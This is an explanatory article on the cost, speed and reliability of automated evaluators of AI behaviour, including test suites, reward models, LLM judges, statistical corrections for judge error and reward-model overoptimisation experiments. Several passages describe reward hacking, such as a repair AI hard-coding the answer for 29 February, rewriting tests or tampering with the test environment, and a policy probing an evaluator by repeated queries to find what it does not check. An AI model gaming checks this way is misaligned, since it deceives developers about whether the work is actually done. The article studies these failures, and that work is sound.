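# Cost and reliability of automated evaluators of AI behaviour

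## What automated evaluators are and how they are compared

An automated evaluator is a program or model that scores an AI system's output or behaviour without a person judging each case. Developers use the scores to train systems, to choose among answers or versions, and to decide what to release. Human judgment remains the usual standard for checking automated evaluators, but human labels are expensive, slow to collect and inconsistent between annotators, as *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out. These problems grow when training needs a continuous supply of scores.

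Automated evaluators differ in price, speed and reliability. They also differ in how their reliability changes once a system learns to score well on them.

### One repair and its judges

Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever someone enters 29 February, and its developers ask an AI to repair it. The AI submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The developers then need to know whether the patch is good.

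The quickest way to find out whether a program works is to run its test suite, a collection of small programs that each feed in an input and compare the result with the expected one. This takes seconds for a small program. A test suite is a rule-based check, an evaluator made of fixed code. An answer matcher is another rule-based check, which compares a reply to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, one known to be correct.

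Other evaluators, such as reward models, never run the program. Developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences to give an output a numerical score, though for code repair they often train it on test results instead. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to output YES or NO for a whole repair attempt. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, which gives a number between 0 and 1. A nearly correct repair can then get 0.4, where a test suite would only return "fail". Small classifiers are closely related models that each answer one narrow question, such as whether a message asks for something dangerous.

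An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade another system's output. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes judges that grade one output at a time (pointwise), pick the better of two (pairwise) or rank a whole list (listwise), each with or without a reference to compare against. These formats can give conflicting results, since a judge may give patch A a 5 and patch B a 4, then prefer B when it compares them directly.

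Developers can make the grading less vague with a rubric, a checklist of criteria. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a model first explores the code and writes criteria for the specific bug, each with a weight from 1 to 3. An LLM judge then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the patch's score is the combined weight of the met criteria divided by that of all the criteria.

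All these judges work from the material they are given. If the decisive fact is elsewhere, for example in a database or in what the program does when it runs, the judge has to guess. You et al. therefore put judges that collect evidence before deciding in a separate category. One commercial example is Anthropic's *Code Review*, which uses several AI agents to examine a proposed change and the surrounding code, then filters out false alarms in a further step.

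People make the final checks. A maintainer, someone responsible for the program, reads the patch and accepts or rejects it. Months later, users may report that the calendar now puts every birthday after February on the wrong day. Automated evaluators stand in for the maintainer's review and the users' reports.

(Many authors also write "verifier", for any evaluator, rule-based or learned, that decides whether an answer is correct. The system that training or selection pushes toward higher scores, here the repairing AI, is the policy.)

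### Price, delay and availability

Price per verdict seems the simplest property to compare, and even here there is a trap. Raghavendra and colleagues give figures for evaluators that a model has to prepare afresh for each bug:

| Evaluator | Preparation, once per bug | Each verdict | Total for 16 patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written tests | $0.499 | $0.001 | $0.515 |
| Model-written rubric with LLM judge | $0.245 | $0.003 | $0.293 |

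A verdict from the tests costs a third as much as one from the rubric, but the tests cost more to prepare. They are more expensive overall for 16 patches and become cheaper only after 127 patches for the same bug. The cost of preparation matters most to a developer who checks a few patches, while the price of each further verdict matters most to one who checks thousands. Anthropic's reviewer is in a different price range, averaging $15–25 per review.

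Delay is the time from output to verdict. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports median waits of 1.2 and 4.7 minutes for a first AI review, depending on whether the reviewing product differs from the one that wrote the code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a slower reviewer, built for depth rather than speed, that takes about 20 minutes on average and leaves approval to a human.

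Maintainers take longer. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, recently accepted changes took a median of about a day from proposal to acceptance, and the slowest tenth took more than 16 days, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Authors spent some of that time on revisions. But a merge does not always reflect a maintainer's considered judgment. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of accepted agent-written changes were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to have read them. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for those that drew a review or comment, though some of the comments came from bots.

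The final verdict can take far longer. According to *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025), developers fix many faults within a week, but most of the rest survive for months or years. Even when automated tools test a program with unusual inputs to expose faults, the median bug they find has been in the code for 324 days, according to *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023). *Latent Mutants* (2025) cites faults that stayed hidden for up to 11 years.

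Availability covers who may ask for a verdict, and how often. An evaluator is queryable if the party it scores can ask for scores repeatedly. The calendar's test suite is queryable when the AI can run it after every edit. Anthropic's reviewer is more restricted. Only an owner, member or collaborator can start a review by comment, and a monthly spending cap can stop reviews entirely. A held-out evaluator is the least available, because developers don't use its scores in training or in choosing among versions. Availability is partly a decision, since the same test suite can be open to the AI or withheld from it.

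### Validity and its two kinds of error

Validity is how closely a score tracks the quality that developers want it to stand for. With a yes-or-no verdict there are two ways to go wrong:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch is good | Correct acceptance | False negative |
| Patch is bad | False positive | Correct rejection |

If the calendar's tests only check 29 February 2024, they will accept a patch that fails in 2028, which is a false positive. If they require one exact wording of an error message, they will reject a correct patch that words it differently, which is a false negative. One test can make both errors, and *R2E-Gym* (2025) calls such tests "toxic tests".

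Evaluations of automated evaluators should report how often each evaluator accepts valid work and how often it rejects failures, and some do. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check the work of web-browsing agents, compares evaluators on both rates and on the cost of repeated use.

How far a developer can trust an acceptance depends on the share of patches that are good, as well as on the evaluator's error rates. Suppose a hypothetical evaluator wrongly accepts 5% of bad patches and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If 200 of 1,000 patches are good, it accepts 190 good patches and 40 bad ones, so about 17% of the patches it accepts are bad. If the AI is working on a harder bug and only 20 of the 1,000 are good, the evaluator accepts 19 good patches and 49 bad ones, so 72% of the patches it accepts are bad, even though its error rates are the same.

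Numerical scores need other measures. Shum and colleagues use the ability to rank a correct attempt first, AUC, and calibration. AUC is the area under a curve that shows the trade-off between the two types of error, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual rate of success. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. If only 60% are, the score overstates how likely success is, though the ranking may still be fine.

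These figures describe an evaluator on a particular collection of outputs. When developers optimise a policy against the evaluator, the outputs change, and robustness is how much of its validity the evaluator keeps.

### How a score becomes a target

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimize for an evaluator's score. The AI writes n patches, the evaluator scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the AI.

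Suppose this AI cannot fix the 29 February bug, so every patch it writes is bad, and each patch has an independent 5% chance of passing the tests. With one attempt, the developer gets a bad patch that passes 5% of the time. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 56%, and with 100 it is 99.4%. (Attempts by one model resemble each other, so the real chance would rise more slowly.) The evaluator is as accurate per patch as before, but choosing a patch because it passed selects for the evaluator's mistakes. Shum and colleagues make a similar point about graded scores, where one mistakenly high score for a wrong attempt can spoil the selection.

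Reinforcement learning goes further, since it changes the policy. The policy produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's internal numbers so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. Then the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. In a common version, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

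$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the evaluator's score for output $y$ on task $x$, and the first term is its average. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its size. With a small $\beta$, the policy can move far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to raise its score. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes outputs toward a higher score, and it increases with more attempts or a weaker penalty.

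Selection requires only that the evaluator's top choice be right, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores across the whole range. An evaluator that confuses middling attempts with poor ones may therefore be good enough for selection but unsuitable for training.

Reward hacking is raising the score without doing what developers wanted the score to measure. The calendar AI could add a line that returns the expected answer for 29 February 2024 and leave everything else broken. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists such hard-coded solutions among its standard examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting the visible tests, tampering with the environment in which tests run, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The AI doesn't have to intend to cheat, because if the hard-coded line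 scores well, training makes lines like it more common.

The older name for the general problem is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. It is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

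*Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both repeat four explanations from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant for why an accurate measure can stop being accurate.

- **Regressional:** the score is quality plus some error, so picking the top score partly picks lucky errors. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, not the best ones.
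- **Extremal:** the link between score and quality held for ordinary outputs and breaks for extraordinary ones. Short patches may tend to be tidy, but the shortest way to stop a function crashing is to delete it.
- **Causal:** score and quality had a common cause, and pushing on the score leaves quality alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers run longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy then produces longer answers that are no better.
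- **Adversarial:** the policy actively manipulates the measure, for instance by rewriting the tests.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the score further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how rare very large discrepancies between the score and the goal are. When they are not rare enough, the highest scores go mostly to outputs that the evaluator has badly misjudged.

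Wang and colleagues describe the same problem as compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score, and the policy shifts toward whichever is easiest to produce. They also apply this to unit tests and answer checkers, which people often assume are safe; for example, a checker that tests only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

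### The claim and its three parts

Developers cannot do without cheap, fast evaluators, even when they have reason to distrust them. Wei explains why in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His conditions for easy verification include verdicts within seconds, many verdicts at once, and low noise. Learning whether a new diet benefits the general population would take years, so nobody could run thousands of training steps on such verdicts. You et al. see the same constraint on evidence-seeking judges, whose delay limits their use in reinforcement learning.

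The worry is that evaluators with low noise may become noisier when they are used in the ways that their speed and low price allow. The broad claim is that an evaluator is easier to game if it is cheap, gives its verdict early or can be queried at will. These are three separate claims, each with its own mechanism.

A cheaper evaluator allows more optimisation pressure because the same budget buys more verdicts. Excluding preparation costs, $100 buys 100,000 verdicts from the model-written tests, about 33,000 from the rubric judge, and between four and six of Anthropic's average reviews. But a cheap evaluator that someone uses only once is under no more pressure than an expensive one, and the money saved can pay for a second, different check.

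An evaluator that scores work early lacks information about its outcomes. When an AI submits a patch, nobody knows which customers will later hit which faults, so an early evaluator has to score signs that usually go with good outcomes, and a policy can learn to produce those signs without the outcomes. Some tasks don't have this problem. For example, a completed Sudoku grid can be fully checked right away.

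The policy, or whoever is steering it, can use queries to find the evaluator's mistakes. For example, if removing a line from a patch and resubmitting it leaves the score unchanged, the evaluator does not check that line. Each query reveals something, even if the evaluator returns only a pass or fail. In reinforcement learning, the policy does not have to make the queries itself, because the training algorithm makes them and uses the results to adjust the policy.

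The three properties usually occur together. The calendar's test suite is cheap, early and queryable, whereas a year of bug reports is none of these, so comparing them cannot show which property made the tests easier to game. Initial validity is another confounder, because a cheap evaluator may have been a poor one before anyone optimised against it. A useful case has to show which property was responsible. Suppose developers train the AI on a random half of a large test suite and hold out the rest. If the trained AI's patches pass the training half far more often than the held-out half, cost and earliness cannot explain the gap, because the two halves are equally cheap and equally early.

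## LLM judges as measuring instruments: how many human labels they save

We need to know how accurate an LLM judge is when nobody is trying to score well on it before we can tell how optimisation affects it.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers from a new model and wants to know what share are correct. People only have time to check a few hundred. An LLM judge can mark all 10,000, but it makes mistakes, and the developer needs human labels to find out how many. The judge is useful here only if it saves more human labels than are needed to check it.

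### Agreement, consistency and bias

LLM judges became popular in 2023, after the paper introducing MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, reported that GPT-4 and human raters preferred the same answer about 80% of the time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) puts the agreement with expert annotators at 85%.

These percentages are hard to interpret, because two raters who guess at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

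$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 84.9% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. For every judge, κ was at least 33 points below raw agreement.

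Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three labels (A is better, B is better, tie) are about equally common, chance agreement is one third, and a raw agreement of 84.9% would give a κ of 0.77. Ties probably explain the rest. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, whereas κ seems to include them, and judges may be bad at recognising ties.

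A judge that shares people's preferences may still be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On MT-Bench, which records which answer people preferred, all 21 judges have a κ between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct labels, κ ranges from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when it repeated the same comparisons, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the worst position bias, a tendency to favour answers in one position. Every pair appeared in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but one won 69%. Bias toward longer answers, a common complaint about earlier judges, was close to zero for all 21 judges, though Norman and colleagues tried only one comparison prompt.

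They also list what each judge cost in April 2026. Some examples:

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | κ on JudgeBench | Position bias (distance from 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 0.875 | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 0.309 | 4.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 0.841 | 3.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | 0.720 | 0.4 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | $0.20 | 0.289 | 19.2 points |
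| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 0.687 | 3.7 points |

If a comparison takes 1,500 tokens (word fragments) of input, a judgment costs between $0.0002 and $0.0075. Running each comparison in both orders to cancel out position bias doubles the cost, and a judge that reasons at length before answering costs more still. Price is a poor guide to quality here, since GPT-oss 120B costs a seventeenth as much as GPT-4o and has more than twice its κ, although GPT-4o is 15 months older.

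### Correcting for the judge's errors

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them with heuristics, such as combining the results of several prompts. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen worked out a more principled correction for estimating the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test.

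Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply it to judges. Let θ be the share of the model's answers that are correct. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Its overall acceptance rate is then

$$q = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$$

and solving for θ gives

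$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

A judge with $s = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.30$ accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 82% of its answers, which is two points too high. If the model is right half the time, the judge accepts 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. The judge's false acceptances and false rejections cancel out when the model is right about 86% of the time. Below that accuracy, false acceptances outnumber false rejections and the raw score is too high. Above it, the raw score is too low.

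Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a similar judge that marked 1,000 answers, and used another 200 human-labelled answers to estimate its error rates. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 values of the true accuracy, θ. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained θ, except at a few of those values. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

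The correction takes human labels, because the developer doesn't know $s$ and $\alpha$ and has to estimate them. With $n_1$ labelled correct answers, $n_0$ labelled wrong answers and $M$ judge verdicts, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{V_q+\theta^2 V_s+(1-\theta)^2 V_\alpha}{(s-\alpha)^2}$$

Here $V_q = q(1-q)/M$ is the variance of the measured acceptance rate, and $V_s = s(1-s)/n_1$ and $V_\alpha = \alpha(1-\alpha)/n_0$ are the variances of the estimates of $s$ and $\alpha$. Buying more verdicts shrinks only $V_q$. The uncertainty about $s$ and $\alpha$ remains, and dividing by $(s-\alpha)^2$ magnifies it. The judge's usefulness depends heavily on $s-\alpha$, how much more often it accepts a correct answer than a wrong one.

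The alternative is to have people check a random sample of answers, without a judge. Choi and colleagues define the label efficiency η as the number of human labels this takes, divided by the number that the judge-assisted method takes for the same precision:

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-\alpha)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]^2}$$

The judge saves human labels if η is above 1. The formula assumes unlimited free verdicts and an ideal split of the human labels between correct and wrong answers.

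Suppose θ is 0.8 and the developer wants a standard error of two percentage points. Without a judge, this takes 400 human labels. The judge with $\alpha = 0.30$ marks about 90% of answers correctly, but its η is about 0.96, so the developer would need 419 labels, more than without the judge. If $\alpha$ is 0.10 instead, the judge's accuracy rises only to 94%, but η rises to about 2.1 and the developer needs 190 labels.

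The judge's 90% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the model is right 80% of the time. A judge that accepted every answer would be 80% accurate without detecting any errors.

Lee and colleagues derive a similar break-even condition. Under this condition, a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers must be more accurate as the model improves. It needs an accuracy of at least about 85% when half of the model's answers are right, 89% when 80% are right, and 96% when 95% are right. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

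### Six pairs out of 56

Choi and colleagues tested eight models on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and eight on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which adds images. Each model judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model per benchmark. The judges saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, but not the correct answer. η was above 1 for 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro.

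The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, with an accuracy of 89% and an η of 1.45. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its accuracy was 84% but η was only 0.25, so a developer would need four times as many labels as without a judge. GPT-5.5 answers 80.5% of these questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

Verdicts also cost money. If a human label costs $c_H$ and a verdict costs $c_L$, the judge-assisted method is cheaper when

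$$\left(\sqrt{A}+\sqrt{\tfrac{c_L}{c_H}D}\right)^2 < \theta(1-\theta)$$

where $A = \theta(1-\theta)/\eta$ and $D = q(1-q)/(s-\alpha)^2$. If verdicts are free, this is the same as requiring η to be above 1.

The judge with $\alpha = 0.10$ saves money only if a human label costs at least 15 times as much as a verdict, which is an easy condition to meet. If a human label costs $1 and a verdict costs $0.003, as in the rubric system of Raghavendra and colleagues, the cheapest plan uses about 208 labels and 6,700 verdicts. It costs $229, compared with $400 for human labels alone.

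Real pairs can be much closer to breaking even. Using API prices from October 2026, Choi and colleagues calculate how much a human label would have to cost before each of their six successful pairs saved money. The thresholds are about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. An expert who earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each question costs $5 a label, so five of the six pairs would save money. The other 50 pairs would not save money at any label price.

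The developer can also save labels without a judge, by asking the model how confident it is in each answer. Choi and colleagues group the answers by confidence and have people label a random sample from each group, in proportion to the group's size. The models' stated confidence was often far too high, but the method still works as long as stated confidence separates better answers from worse ones. With 200 labels, this method estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with a typical error of 2.46 points. Simple random sampling would need about 250 labels to do as well.

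### Prediction-powered inference and the factor of two

A judge with an η below 1 may still be useful, because the correction formula ignores some of the information in the human labels. In a random sample, each label shows both whether the model's answer was right and whether the judge graded it correctly, but the formula uses the labels only to estimate $s$ and $\alpha$.

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's scores with human labels. The developer averages the judge's scores over all the unlabelled answers, then adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the labelled ones. If the judge accepts 82% of the unlabelled answers, and on the labelled ones it accepts two points more than people do, the estimate is 80%. A refined version weights the judge's scores by how informative they are. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from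 human labels alone, but the developer has to estimate that weight, which adds some error when there are few labels.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this method makes each human label worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They also prove that no other unbiased method can beat it if it treats the judge as a black box. Here are the labels needed in the earlier example, assuming unlimited free verdicts:

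| | Judge with α = 0.30 | Judge with α = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the judge | 90% | 94% |
| Labels without a judge | 400 | 400 |
| Labels with the correction formula | 419 | 190 |
| Labels with prediction-powered inference | 217 | 131 |

So the 90% judge saves almost half of the labels. The results of Choi and colleagues therefore apply to judges combined with the correction formula, and the same judges could save more labels with the other method.

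The correction formula's one advantage is that its labels can come from another model's answers. Suppose the developer only has labels for last year's model, which was right half the time. The judge with $\alpha = 0.30$ accepted 12.5 points too many of that model's answers. Plain prediction-powered inference would subtract 12.5 points from the new model's 82% and give 69.5%, although the true figure is 80%. The correction formula still gives 80%, provided that $s$ and $\alpha$ are the same for both models. Lee and colleagues see the same pattern in simulations.

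A developer who tests many models could therefore spread the cost of one set of labels across them. This is risky because a newer model may make more convincing mistakes, which would raise $\alpha$, and the developer could detect the increase only by collecting new labels.

Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the new model is right. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many verdicts the developer collects.

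Equivalently, the condition is that the judge agrees with the truth no more often than a judge that accepts every answer. A highly accurate judge can meet this condition. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and the judge rejects all of its wrong answers plus an equal number of correct ones. The judge is 99% accurate, but half of its rejections are mistakes, and each human label used with it is worth only 1.98 labels used without it.

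The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that the developer labels a random sample. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's accuracy makes sense only if judging is about as hard as answering. The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many, like the 90% judge in the example, raises the limit from 2 to 4.

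In experiments with 2024 models, the gains were usually smaller than the theorem's limit. On MMLU, the multiple-choice predecessor of MMLU-Pro, yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when the strongest models judged Llama-2-7B. GPT-4's gain on MT-Bench was also below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, and the gain then slightly exceeded two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B, which is 5% less accurate.

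Those models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. Developers most want to measure the newest and strongest models, for which a stronger judge is hardest to find.

### Panels of judges

If judges made independent mistakes, a panel of 32 would be far more accurate than one judge. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$, then $k$ judges are only worth

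$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, 32 judges are worth 1.9, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 LLM judges on three tasks from ChaosNLI, a dataset of questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. When they counted each verdict as right or wrong, the 32 judges together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes.

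People often disagree about these questions. ChaosNLI has 100 human labels for each, so Li and colleagues could also compare the spread of the panel's votes with the spread of human labels. On this measure, the panel did as well as 2.3, 3.4 or 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that adding another 32 similar judges would be equivalent to adding about 0.1 people. On a set of online comments rated for toxicity by people, a different panel of 32 judges did as well as 1.5 people.

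Choosing the members carefully helps a little. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five or seven judges and found that the most accurate individual judges never formed the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strongest judges were partly redundant. Since they chose and scored the panels on the same items, some of this small gain may be luck. (All of these figures are for panels that no policy is training against.)

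### Where judges are most useful

Counting saved labels undersells judges, because developers often don't need an exact accuracy.

Sometimes a developer only wants to know which of several models is best. If $s$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every model, the judge's acceptance rates rank the models correctly without any correction. The gaps between models shrink, and with the 90% judge a 10-point difference appears as 6.5 points, but verdicts are cheap, so the developer can compensate by using more questions.

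A judge's error rate often differs between models. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, as an answer key for ten of the best models, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. Where the key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong, and better models give more correct answers to those questions. In the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. Judges are probably safer for comparing two versions of one system, because their mistakes are likely to be similar.

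The 90% judge is more useful for screening answers than for the correction formula, where it increased the number of human labels needed. Suppose it marks 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and rejects 140 of the wrong answers and 40 of the correct ones. Someone who reads the 180 rejected answers finds 140 mistakes, almost four times the 36 or so they would find by reading 180 answers at random. The judge still misses the other 60 wrong answers.

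Judges are also useful when they are much stronger than the model they mark. This is common, since many companies run small models to save money but can afford a large one to check a sample of the output. The factor of two also doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator for the task.

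## Experiments in which the true score is known

If training raises the score an evaluator gives, the outputs may have improved, or the policy may have learned to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. A developer can't tell which happened from the score alone. People can check the outputs, but at 400 labels per accuracy estimate, as in the earlier example, following a training run through 50 checkpoints would take 20,000 labels. People may also miss mistakes that look convincing.

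Some researchers build a task in which a program can compute the true score of every output. They then optimise a policy against a less accurate evaluator and track both scores. The true score is artificial, so the results may not carry over to tasks that people care about.

### A large reward model as the truth

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the true scores. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, while scoring the results with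 the gold model.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence. To compute this, take the answers that the new policy gives, work out how many times likelier each one is under the new policy than under the old one, and average the logarithms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right]$$

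An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. If the new policy makes every answer it gives ten times as likely as it was before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. Best-of-n selection makes high-scoring answers more common by keeping only the top-scoring answer, so it also has a divergence, equal to $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fit the true score well, one for best-of-n selection and one for reinforcement learning:

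$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α is roughly how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight β in the training objective.) Both curves rise, peak and fall while the proxy's score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n curve then peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which takes about 150 answers per question:

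| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these illustrative numbers, a developer who picks the best of 16 answers gets 90% of the possible gain, and one who picks the best of 1,000 loses only 5% of it. Best-of-n selection does serious damage only when n is very large. Gao and colleagues based their formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

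The same coefficients would put the reinforcement learning peak at a $d$ of about 20. But each method has its own coefficients, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so $d$ is a poor way to compare them. Plotting the true score against the proxy's score makes the methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain why the true score falls rather than levelling off. If true quality and random error are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected true score. The rise is a fraction of the proxy's gain, equal to the variance of the true score divided by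 the variance of the proxy score. If true quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't.

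Among evaluators of the same kind, the cheaper ones were easier to overoptimise. They were also less accurate before optimisation, which is the confounder described in the first section. There was weak evidence that proxies that predicted unseen labels equally well were also equally robust to optimisation, whether their accuracy came from size or from data. If that is right, cheaper evaluators are easier to overoptimise here only because they are less accurate.

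Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy is better at finding a proxy's mistakes. When they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. They tried only these two sizes, and thought both too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Penalising drift from the starting model did no better than stopping the training early, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

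*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve, so a policy can overoptimise even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. However, the "true" score was only how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

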